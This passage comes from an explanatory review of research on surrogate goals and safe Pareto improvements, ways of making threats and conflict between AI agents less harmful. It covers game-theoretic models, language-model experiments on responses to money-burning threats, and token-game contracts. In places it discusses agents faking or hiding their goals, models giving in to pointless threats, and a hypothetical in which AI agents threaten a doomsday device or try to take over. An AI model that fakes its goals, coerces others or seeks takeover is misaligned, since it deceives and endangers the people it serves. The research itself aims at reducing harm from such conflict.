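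*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) uses a short model to examine the size of this trade-off. Alice knows how much she would lose by carrying out each threat and picks the one with the smaller loss, while Bob knows only the probabilities. Bob's gain from adopting the surrogate is the probability that Alice carries out her threat, times the harm he would have suffered, times the probability that she prefers the surrogate. His loss arises because, under Nash's bargaining solution, he gives up half a unit more if Alice would lose one unit less by carrying out the surrogate threat.

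The table works through Baumann's example, in which Bob's uncertainty about each cost follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and Alice's threats are fully credible.

| How much cheaper the surrogate threat is on average | Chance that Alice chooses it | Average rise in Bob's payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

If an executed default threat would harm Bob by 100, he should clearly make the surrogate a very attractive target. Raising the chance of deflection from 50% to 98% makes him give up about 1.2 more per threat but, if Alice carries out half her threats, prevents about 24 in expected harm. If the harm were only 5, his best choice would be between 1 and 2, and about 15% of threats would still target his real goal.

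These figures are only illustrative. The gain assumes that Alice carries out some threats, whereas Nash's solution assumes that the two sides always reach a deal. Baumann admits that his choice of starting point for the bargaining is debatable and says he is mostly interested in the general pattern. The conclusion that more deflection means worse terms for Bob does not depend on the exact numbers.

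Alice may also be unsure how much the agent cares about the surrogate. A companion model in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) compares how vulnerable each goal seems to her. If her gain rises in proportion to the target's vulnerability, she compares the two goals' average vulnerability, and the surrogate's needs to be only slightly higher. But if she worries mainly about threatening something the agent turns out not to care about, the surrogate has to look much more vulnerable than the original goal to make up for her doubts.

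Suppose Alice knows exactly how vulnerable Bob's original goal is, but is only about two-thirds confident that her estimate for the surrogate is right to within a factor of 2.7. Under the more cautious of Baumann's two formulas, her median estimate for the surrogate must be 1.65 times as high as for the original goal before she will threaten the surrogate instead. If she is about two-thirds confident only to within a factor of 7.4, the median must be 7.4 times as high. Baumann isn't sure that real threateners have preferences like these.

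### Paying the threatener to take the surrogate seriously

Bob could offset Alice's doubts by making surrogate threats more attractive to her. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a version in which the agent need not change its goals. It only has to respond to a surrogate threat as it would to an equally credible default threat that would leave the threatener worse off, by some fixed ratio, if carried out. With a ratio of 2, a surrogate threat that would leave Alice 1 unit worse off if she carried it out is as likely to win a concession as a default threat that would leave her 2 units worse off. She has less to lose if the agent refuses, which gives her a reason to try the surrogate threat.

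In the threat game, this discount makes up for only a small risk that the agent is bluffing about its surrogate goal, in which case it would never concede to a surrogate threat. With a ratio of 2, Alice prefers the surrogate threat only if she puts the chance of a bluff below about 9%. Even if carrying out the surrogate threat cost her nothing, she would prefer it only if that chance were below 20%, because she would save just 2 and would risk losing the 10 she is demanding.

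Bob's agent could instead concede more often to surrogate threats. If Alice thought there was a 30% chance of a bluff, the agent would have to concede about 71% of the time, up from 50%. Bob would lose about 7 per threat instead of 5, still far less than the 55 he loses without a surrogate. But Alice would earn more than 6 per threat instead of 4, which would give her and others more reason to make threats. If she thought a bluff was more likely than not, she would stay with the default threat even if the agent promised to concede every time.

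### Making the new goal believable

Threateners act on what they believe about a target's goals, so an agent could pretend to have a surrogate goal. If Alice saw through the pretence, she would threaten the original goal. She might also mistake a real surrogate goal for a pretence. Baumann argues that this mistake leaves the target no worse off than before, because it still cares about its original goal and responds to threats against that goal as usual.

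People usually infer others' goals from their behaviour. Someone who often takes trouble to stay alive, for example, values survival. But a good surrogate goal has almost no effect on everyday behaviour, so observers see little evidence of it. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that an agent could spend resources on the surrogate to show that it cares, but this would waste some of what the surrogate is meant to protect. Once the agent has adopted the goal, it also has a reason to hide it, since revealing what it dreads may attract threats, so it is easier to announce the change before making it.

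AI systems might have better ways to prove their goals. Developers could build in a surrogate goal from the start and make the system's goals open to inspection. A threatener might also be able to run a faithful simulation of the target and see how it responds. The proposal depends heavily on methods like these, because a target could easily announce a surrogate goal it doesn't have.

Threateners may also assume that a target dislikes whatever others of its type dislike. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example of a fist fight, in which your opponent assumes that a punch in the face will hurt you because it hurts everyone. If you said you dreaded a light tap on the chest even more, your opponent would not believe you. A large share of the population might have to adopt the same surrogate before anyone took it seriously, which may partly explain why surrogate goals are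 rare among people. Baumann mentions anger at the burning of flags or holy books as a possible human example, though he calls this debatable and doubts that anyone chose it deliberately.

A punch, unlike a tap, can also knock you unconscious and stop you from fighting back. An agent that wanted to treat the two alike would have to act as if the tap had disabled it. The same problem arises in conflicts between major powers, where carrying out a threat often weakens the target's ability to resist the next one. A threatener who wants that advantage has a reason to ignore the surrogate.

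### Protecting the surrogate itself

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea while discussing how to keep an AI from maximising what people least want, but he argued that it fails. An agent that has really come to dread platinum spheres has its own reasons to protect itself from threats to make them. By its new values, it still loses an average of 55 per threat. It might therefore adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, or delete the first. Either change would defeat the purpose because threateners could no longer rely on the agent to care about the spheres.

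Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes, perhaps by coming to value its modified goals for their own sake. He concedes that it isn't clear how to do this. A complete ban on goal changes could also block others that the agent had good reason to make. He does not think the problem is insurmountable, and he expects it not to arise for updateless agents. Such an agent could respond to surrogate threats as if it cared about the spheres because doing so is part of the policy that best serves its original goals.

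A commenter on Baumann's essay suggested that the surrogate goal should be to prevent something that happens naturally, often enough to be worth preventing but easy to prevent. If threats were the only source of platinum spheres, the agent could solve its problem by ceasing to care about them, but it would have a reason to keep caring if they also appeared occasionally by accident. The goal would also be more credible, because others would see the agent using resources to prevent the spheres. The drawback is a small but permanent distraction from the agent's real goals, which Baumann's original design was meant to avoid.

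### Threats against several targets at once

A surrogate goal may also fail because a threat affects more than one party. Suppose Alice threatens to kill Bob, and his relatives also want him to live. That threat puts pressure on the whole family. If each family member has adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat against Bob's surrogate puts pressure only on him, so Alice may still prefer to threaten his life.

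The relatives could all adopt the same surrogate, but people whose goals overlap only partly would then face threats otherwise aimed mainly at others. Baumann's solution is a shared rule that assigns a surrogate to every real goal and gives similar goals similar surrogates. He calls agreeing on such a rule a difficult coordination problem. Some agents might also gain by breaking the rule, for example by choosing an unusual surrogate in the hope that fewer threateners would target it.

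### Testing the idea in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether developers can get a language model to treat burned money as if it were real harm. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then had people review each one twice and correct most of them. In one scenario, a restaurant owner turns down an expensive listing in a directory run by a fraudulent company. The company then threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn that amount of its own money instead.

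Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A model with the right surrogate goal should ignore this threat. Without this check, a model that conceded to any threat could appear to have adopted the goal.

The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat someone burning $1,000 exactly like someone spending $1,000 to harm its user financially. The prompt included examples of surrogate threats, ordinary threats and harmless remarks about fire or money.

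The second method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model weaker than GPT-4, on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the most successful version, they recorded the model's responses to each default threat and trained it to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threat. These responses still discussed rumours or attack ads, even though the surrogate threat was to burn money. This version worked surprisingly well, although the researchers had thought the mismatch might confuse the model.

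The third method broke the task into three steps, each with a separate prompt:

1. One prompt asked the model whether the scenario contained a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If it did, a second prompt asked the model to rewrite the scenario with an ordinary threat of equal cost.
3. A third prompt asked the model to respond to the rewritten scenario, without mentioning surrogate goals.

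The fourth method was the same except that the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

Separate prompts were important because a prompt that identifies a threat as a surrogate also reveals that no real harm will follow. The model may then be less likely to concede, which would give Alice a reason to go back to the default threat. In the third step, the model receives only an ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, its response must therefore be exactly the same as if that threat had actually been made.

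### How the researchers measured success

A model with a good surrogate goal should concede to surrogate threats as often as it would have conceded to the matching default threats. If the unmodified model gives in to the threat to spread rumours 30% of the time, the modified model should give in to the threat to burn money 30% of the time.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often each model conceded. For each scenario, they compared the model's concession rate under the surrogate threat after the change with its rate under the default threat before the change. The score is the average squared difference between these rates over all scenarios, so a score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

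With small samples, even a perfect method would seem to make a model respond differently to the two threats. If a model's true concession rate were 50% for both threats, the rates in two sets of 20 responses would typically differ by about 16 points by chance. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this noise, so their corrected scores are right on average but can fall slightly below zero when the true difference is tiny.

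The researchers also tested for side effects. An agent that is averse to burning money might waste its user's resources campaigning against art installations that burn banknotes. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In 266, someone planned to burn the money, and in the other 950 it was at risk by accident. The researchers then measured how much each method changed the model's willingness to intervene.

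### Fine-tuning and separate steps beat a plain prompt

Fine-tuning best matched the models' responses to default threats. The three-step method was nearly as good, while the plain prompt was much worse and also had the most side effects overall.

| What the researchers checked | Plain prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate threats treated like default threats | Poor match | Best match | Close second |
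| Responses to default threats | Noticeable change | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Resistance to pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally good | Good across models |
| Typical change when money might burn without a threat | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points | 1 to 5 points at most |
| Scores on general ability tests | Fell for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

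The ability tests covered general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The plain prompt made Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, do much worse on them, apparently because it declined to answer more often. GPT-4, which was about as capable, did no worse. But the prompt made GPT-4 much more likely to decline to say whether it agreed with various statements about values and ambitions. The models that answered mostly gave the same answers as before.

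Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it interferes least with the model's other behaviour. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original text and responds as usual. Fine-tuning matched the target behaviour slightly better, but the researchers tried it only on GPT-3.5. The three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios on GPT-3.5, because the model refused to rewrite many of the threats.

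Fine-tuning worked better with a model's own responses than with responses from the more capable GPT-4. This fits the aim of keeping the model's existing bargaining behaviour and changing only what triggers it. An agent trained to imitate a different bargainer might become easier or harder to extort, which would benefit one side at the other's expense.

### Models that never gave in, and models that gave in to anything

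In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to concede to threats. A surrogate goal is trivial to implement in such a model, since it ignores threats against the surrogate and the original goal alike, but it is useless for deflecting threats, because a threatener has no more reason to target the surrogate than the original. The researchers wanted more varied behaviour, so they rewrote the instructions to remind the models that conceding is sometimes rational and to tell them always to give in to highly effective threats.

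Other models, even strong ones, made the opposite mistake and often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from. If someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves otherwise, they probably have a reason to think the other person cares about bread. The researchers therefore added instructions to ignore silly or harmless threats.

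These defaults affect how far the results apply outside the experiment. The methods largely preserved a model's bargaining behaviour, but the researchers had first used detailed instructions to produce behaviour worth preserving. An agent that concedes to harmless threats would be very easy to extort, because a threatener could choose whichever threat was easiest to make. Learning to ignore harmless threats would be more urgent for such an agent than learning to take one particular harmless threat seriously.

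### What the experiments left out

The models date from 2023 and 2024. Current systems are far more capable and might recognise and translate threats more reliably. They might also be more likely to realise that a threat is harmless, and the three-step method depends on the responding model not knowing this. An agent that negotiates for weeks and remembers earlier exchanges could work it out.

The models could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, Bob might answer an advertising campaign with one of his own, but it isn't obvious what the matching response to burned money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues raise this problem, along with threats that involve a third party. Each of their scenarios also paired the surrogate threat with a clear default threat. Outside the experiment, an agent would often have to guess what the threatener would otherwise have done, and a clever threatener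 might hint at something terrible to win a larger concession.

The experiments included no real adversary, so they did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal, prefer to target it, or find a way to exploit it. They provide evidence that developers can make an agent respond to surrogate threats in the right way, but not that threats would move to the surrogate. The researchers suggest that future tests measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

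DiGiovanni's agenda proposes further tests, which focus on whether models understand safe Pareto improvements and keep them available as an option. Researchers would check whether models recommend hasty commitments that rule out such improvements, fail to suggest them when they would clearly help, or misunderstand how they work even after reading about them. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given plenty of background material, but he calls this evidence anecdotal.

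A later guide, *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for the first of these tests and invites collaborators to join a private code repository, but reports no results. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists several more essays on bargaining from 2026 and a plan for 2027, but no new experiment on surrogate goals.

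## Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal makes executed threats less harmful without changing the bargaining. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) extend this idea to all kinds of conflict. An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however they would otherwise have bargained. The name comes from economics, where a Pareto improvement is a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody.

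### Agreeing without a forecast

Suppose two drivers about to play Chicken can first sign a binding contract to toss a coin and have the loser swerve. This would rule out a crash, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would rather play the game. If both expect to win, no single outcome looks to both like an improvement on playing. Even a driver who expects to lose has a reason to pretend otherwise, so the two may argue about what would happen without a contract instead of about who should swerve.

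An SPI avoids this argument by replacing the whole game with one in which each outcome is at least as good for both drivers as its counterpart in the original. If they would have crashed, they get a less bad outcome. If one of them would have won, that driver still wins and gets at least as much as before. The drivers can disagree completely about who would have won and still both want to agree to the new game.

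The formal definition comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). Write G for the original game, G′ for its replacement, and Π(G) for whatever outcome the players would reach in G. Then G′ is an SPI on G if, with certainty and for every player,

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)),

where u is the player's payoff, judged by that player's real goals. Nobody knows Π, the way the players would resolve each game. The inequality must hold for every Π that fits some stated assumptions, so nobody has to put probabilities on the outcomes or agree on a prediction.

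DiGiovanni gives a more general definition, in which an SPI is a rule *f* that turns the agents' strategies *p* into new strategies *f*(*p*). Every agent must do at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p*, for every *p* in some specified range. A wider range makes the guarantee stronger.

### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each country's parliament appoints a commission as its representative to decide what to do. The parliaments trust their commissions' judgement more than their own, but they don't know what the commissions will choose.

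Each country can demand the desert or yield it, and can raise an army or not. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 draft of the paper gives these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

| | Bobbesia demands, with army | Bobbesia yields, with army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia yields, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands, with army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland yields, with army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
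| Aliceland demands, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise one. That leaves the four outcomes at the top left, which form a game of Chicken. If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war and each lose 3.

The parliaments can improve on this by giving their commissions two public, binding instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and each must treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were a war. The parliaments could enforce the second instruction by paying the commissions as though a clash were worth −3, when it is really worth 1 to each country. The commissions then face the same payoffs as in the armed game. If they would have gone to war, they now send their leaders to make incompatible demands, and each country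 gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as before.

In one possible way of playing the original game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. Under the new instructions, the average rises to 1. But the parliaments can see that they should issue the instructions without knowing these figures.

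Each parliament must make its instructions conditional on the other's, or one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. A parliament might order its commission to play the new game if the other side's orders are identical, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional orders can make any SPI stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its orders alone. They assume that each side expects to do at least as well in the original game as the worst result the other side could force on it.

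### What the guarantee assumes

The argument needs two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action (one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do), and deleting such actions from the game doesn't change how they play. This removes the unarmed options from the original Demand Game. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs (multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant) turns one into the other. The armed and unarmed games have the same structure, so the representatives choose corresponding actions in both.

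Oesterheld and Conitzer describe representatives who satisfy both assumptions. Each has a book with one page for every possible game structure and a recommended action on each page. To play a game, a representative crosses out the dominated actions, finds the page with the matching structure and does what it recommends. The books may differ in how aggressive their advice is, and two aggressive books will lead to a clash. The SPI works whatever the books recommend, because both representatives turn to the same page for the new game as for the old one.

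The same reasoning helps an outsider decide which game other people should play. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) start with a version of Chicken, delete a dominated action and replace each remaining payoff *x* with 2*x* + 4. This raises every payoff in their example, so the players should prefer the new version even if nobody can predict who would swerve in either version.

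Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the assumption about dominated actions becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments, delegate to others or play repeatedly. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, cooperating can be sensible even though defecting is always better in a single round. An SPI therefore requires that only the principals, and not their representatives, can make binding commitments. If all the AI systems involved can make credible commitments, somebody would have to take that ability away from the representatives.

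### Surrogate goals and simulated wars

DiGiovanni describes the Demand Game as something like a surrogate goal adopted by both sides. The commissions treat a harmless clash as a war, just as Bob's agent treats burned money as an attack on his business. With an ordinary surrogate goal, only the target changes its representative's goals, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call a unilateral SPI.

In the threat game, suppose Alice would lose 1.9 by carrying out a threat against Bob's surrogate goal, slightly less than the 2 she would lose by carrying out the default threat. She then has no reason to use the default threat, and the only important difference is that Bob now loses nothing if she carries out her threat.

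This example doesn't quite meet Oesterheld and Conitzer's conditions. When Bob's agent concedes, both threats earn Alice 10, so the surrogate threat is better for her only when the agent refuses. The default threat is therefore only weakly dominated. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't assume that players drop weakly dominated actions, because the order of removal can change the result. DiGiovanni calls the surrogate goal an approximate SPI and notes that Alice might raise her demands very slightly because an executed threat now costs her less.

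Simulated conflict is another special case. The parties commit to bargain as they otherwise would have and, if they fail to agree, to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a war over land worth 100, and each side would lose 30 from the fighting. On average, a real war is worth 50 to Strongland and −10 to Weakville. A simulated war gives each side the same chance of winning the land but is worth 80 and 20 on average, because both sides avoid the losses from fighting.

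Both countries must commit to bargaining as before, as if a war would still do 30 in damage to each of them. Weakville would rather give up all the land than fight a real war, since fighting would leave it 10 worse off on average. If it could count on a harmless simulation instead, it would hold out for at least 20. Strongland's minimum would rise from 50 to 80, and there would be almost nothing left to negotiate. The commitment has to be very strong, because the loser of the simulation must hand over the land even though its army is intact.

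DiGiovanni mentions single combat and "counting coup" (the Plains Indian practice of winning honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him) as possible historical precedents, but cautions that both differ from SPIs in important ways. Simulated conflict is also an example of renegotiation. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies renegotiation as a way to transform the agents' whole strategies.

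### Token games

Delegation works only if each side can check that the other's representative acts on its new goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider this unattainable when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own minds. They propose that the players use a *token game* instead. The players first commit to what they will do in the real game for each combination of token actions, which mean nothing in themselves. Each player then privately writes an action on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. Anybody can check afterwards whether the players kept their word, so a court or a concern for reputation could enforce the deal.

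*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In its version of Chicken, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede without a contract, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But conceding produces the highest total in the game, 8, which the drivers can share.

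| What the drivers write | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

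Each payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. The token game therefore has the same structure as the original without the option to concede, and no payoff is lower. If each driver would have dared one time in six, the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

The drivers must still crash some of the time, because the token game needs a bad outcome to keep its structure. The winner has to get at least 5, and the total is at most 8, so the loser can get at most 3. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from 4 to 2, so every other gap must also shrink by half. A crash was 14 worse than winning and must now be 7 worse, which gives a payoff of −2. No formula that treats the two drivers alike can raise the crash payoff above that.

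### When a token game can help

Every SPI of this type must transform each player's payoffs by a straight-line formula like the one above. This is a severe restriction, because the formulas must preserve the payoffs of any *unimprovable* outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If two such outcomes have different payoffs, each player's line has two fixed points, so no payoff can change. Even one such outcome blocks a player's gains if its payoff to that player lies strictly between their lowest and highest, because tilting the line around that point would raise the payoffs on one side and lower those on the other.

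The table gives the conditions for each type of commitment. These conditions apply to the outcomes that remain after the players drop dominated actions, and exclude the trivial case in which only one payoff remains.

| What the players can commit to | When an SPI exists |
|---|---|
| Plain token game, two players | No remaining outcome is unimprovable, or there is one unimprovable payoff and it is each player's best or worst. If it is an extreme for only one player, it must be possible to raise all of that player's other payoffs without changing the other player's. |
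| Token game with money burning, two players | No remaining outcome is unimprovable, or there is one unimprovable payoff, it is the best for at least one player, and that player has another possible payoff. |
| Token game with payments, any number of players | No remaining outcome has the highest possible total, or some player gets the same payoff in all that do. This payoff must be that player's best or worst, and the player must have another possible payoff. |
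| Token game with an outside bettor | Some remaining outcome has less than the highest possible total, and somebody will pay to bet on it. |

In a plain token game, players can use only lotteries over the original outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 paper gives the example of a dispute over a seaway in which one country would get 5 and the other 0. The countries can instead get 5 and 2 on average by running a lottery between two outcomes they would normally avoid, worth (8, −1) and (−1, 8).

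Burning money can produce payoffs that no lottery over the original outcomes can. In one game, the players need to raise a payoff of (4, 0) to (5, 0), but no lottery can give the first player more than 4 without also giving the second player more than 0. So they choose an outcome worth (5, 5), and the second player commits to destroying the extra 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if a two-player game has no plain token SPI, money burning can benefit only one of the players.

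An outside bettor makes SPIs possible in almost every game. In Chicken without the option to concede, for example, every outcome except a crash is worth a total of 6. The drivers sell a security that pays 24 if they both write "dare". If they do, they choose an outcome worth 6 instead of crashing and pay the holder 24, which leaves each of them with −9, the same as in a crash. A bettor who thinks there is a one in 36 chance of this would pay up to two-thirds of a unit for the security, which the drivers split and keep whatever happens. The bettor must have no influence on how the drivers play, because the bettor profits when both dare.

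Extortion is a difficult case for token games. Suppose Alice decides whether to make a binding threat while Bob decides whether he would concede, and neither knows the other's choice. If Alice makes no threat, they get 0 each. If she makes one and Bob concedes, she gets 10 and he gets −10. Both outcomes have the highest possible total, zero, so neither can be improved for one player without hurting the other. Each player's payoff differs between the two outcomes, so there is no SPI with plain tokens, money burning or payments.

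An outside bettor would help only if Bob could afford to pay 100, and everything he owns is worth 50. Alice and Bob would sell the bettor a security that pays 102 when their tokens amount to an executed threat. In that case, Alice would leave the animals alone and pay the holder 2, and Bob would pay the other 100. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that payments have no budget limits, which is unlikely to be true for a target facing an enormous threat.

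Delegation can deal with this case. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider token games that give the representatives new goals. These games can replace any outcome that leaves room for improvement, including an executed threat, without changing the other outcomes. The players could do the same without representatives if each could prove what it would have done by default. Easily enforced commitments therefore fail against extortion, and the ones that work require each side to see how the other makes decisions.

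### The difficulty of finding an SPI

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2022 that deciding whether a game has an SPI of their original type, without tokens, is NP-complete. No known method solves every large problem in this class quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The players must find a set of actions in the original game that reproduces the structure of the remaining game with better payoffs, which is like searching a large network for a copy of a smaller one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld showed in 2025 that deciding whether players can create an SPI just by promising not to use certain actions is equally hard.

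Token games are much easier because players can create new payoffs by mixing outcomes. With payments, an algorithm only has to choose two numbers for each player, the slope and height of the line, and every condition is a simple inequality. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) solve this with linear programming, a fast, standard technique. The same method can find the SPI with the largest average gain, or the one with the largest gain for whichever player benefits least. It also works for money burning.

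The new algorithms don't solve the 2022 problem any faster, because they look for a different type of SPI. They are also fast only relative to the size of the payoff table, and the table for a real negotiation between major powers could be too large for anyone to write down.

### Random games

To see how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1. For each game, they calculated the largest gain in the players' combined payoff that an SPI could bring if all the remaining outcomes were equally likely. Games without an SPI count as zero in the averages below.

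| Type of commitment | Games with an SPI | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Agree on a single outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Give representatives new goals | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Give representatives new goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Plain token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

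Token games with payments do far better than the other approaches, but most of their advantage comes from the 33% of all games where an SPI helps only one player. Both players can gain in about 13% of games, compared with 8% for plain token games and 12% for new goals with payments. A one-sided SPI still satisfies the definition because nobody loses, but the player who doesn't gain has little reason to adopt it.

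Drawing the payoffs from a bell curve gave similar results. If players also drop actions that do worse than some *mixture* of alternatives, the share of games with an SPI rises for every type of commitment. For token games with payments, it rises to 51.6%.

Random games are nevertheless a poor model of extortion. All their payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so no outcome is a hundred times worse than the others. The gains also depend on every remaining outcome being equally likely, while the worst outcomes of real conflicts may be rare. More importantly, two outcomes in a random game almost never have exactly the same total payoff. In the threat game, two outcomes tie because a concession just moves resources from Bob to Alice, and this tie rules out an SPI with payments.

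Breaking the tie doesn't help much. Suppose the resources that Alice demands are still worth 10 to her, but their value to Bob varies:

| Bob's loss if he concedes | SPI with payments | Greatest possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Alice gains, Bob doesn't | She gets 1 instead of 0 when she makes no threat |
| 10 | None | None |
| 11 | Bob gains, Alice doesn't | He loses about 91 instead of 100 when an executed threat would have followed |

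Under the contract in the last row, Alice would still carry out her threat about nine times in ten. If an experiment recorded only whether an SPI existed, both the first and last rows would count as successes.

### Whether lower stakes change how people play

All these schemes depend on players treating games with the same structure alike. In standard theory they should, because rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change which gambles that player prefers. But the token game in the Chicken example halves the stakes, and drivers might dare more often when a crash would be less bad for them.

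In that example, if each driver would have dared one time in six in the original game, both still do better on average in the token game as long as they dare less than 47% of the time. But they would no longer be guaranteed to do at least as well in every individual case. Two drivers who would both have swerved and received 3 could now both dare and get −2.

In the Demand Game, every outcome of the new game is worth a total of 2, so bolder commissions can't reduce the countries' combined payoff, but they can change how it is divided. If only Aliceland's commission becomes bolder once war is impossible, Bobbesia may lose a desert that it would otherwise have shared.

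Rescaling only one player's payoffs is riskier. In another version of Chicken, the first driver gets 6 for winning and the second gets 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct an SPI with payments that raises the first driver's payoff from a crash from −9 to −6 and leaves the second driver's at −9. If the drivers had settled the original game by its cooperative-competitive value, which gives more to the driver who can do the other more relative damage, each would have received 3.5. In the new game, a crash hurts the first driver less, so the same rule gives the first driver 5 and the second only 2, which is 1.5 less than without the SPI.

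The context can also affect how people play. A commission that would hesitate to order an invasion might willingly send its leader to make the same demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects decisions belongs in the description of the game, and they set such cases aside. They also note that the rewards may change. In the usual story behind Chicken, drivers win admiration by taking a grave risk, so a contract that removes the risk may also remove the admiration.

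In the language-model experiments on surrogate goals, the three-step method avoided a similar problem by hiding the substitution from the model that chose the response. Players in a token game can't be kept unaware of the change in stakes, because they sign the contract that makes it.

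## Whether self-interested agents would adopt these policies in time

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves nobody worse off once everyone has adopted it. But each agent must decide whether to adopt it without knowing what the others will do, and the Center on Long-Term Risk describes three reasons an agent might not. It may fear that others who adopt the SPI will bargain harder, or that those who don't will bargain harder against agents that do. The parties may also insist on different SPIs, which would leave them with the same kind of dispute they were trying to make harmless.

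### Programs that renegotiate

The most developed answer to these worries relies on renegotiation. Each agent writes a program to bargain for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. DiGiovanni and colleagues build a renegotiation program from two parts. The first is a default program, which bargains however its owner would have bargained anyway. The second is a rule that proposes replacements for bad outcomes, where a replacement must be at least as good for both sides. The program then works as follows:

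1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if the two defaults met.
3. If that outcome leaves room for improvement, it compares the replacements that the two programs propose.
4. If the proposals match, both programs carry out the replacement. If they don't, the default outcome stands.

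DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Their demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. If both had used renegotiation programs, they could have made the same demands but proposed that, if talks failed, each would try to take over without doomsday devices. Both agents prefer this outcome to the doomsday device going off, though it is still grim.

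Adding renegotiation to a default program seems to carry little risk, because the program reverts to its default whenever the other side doesn't cooperate. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to do worse by adding renegotiation, as long as the agent believes that others won't treat the new program worse than the old one. But renegotiation only works if both sides' programs propose exactly the same replacement, which brings back the problem of agreeing on one.

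### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this problem with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for Erin and Frank. A Monday meeting is worth 3 to Erin and 1 to Frank, a Tuesday meeting 1 to Erin and 3 to Frank, and a Wednesday meeting 1 to each. If the assistants choose different days, there is no meeting and both get 0.

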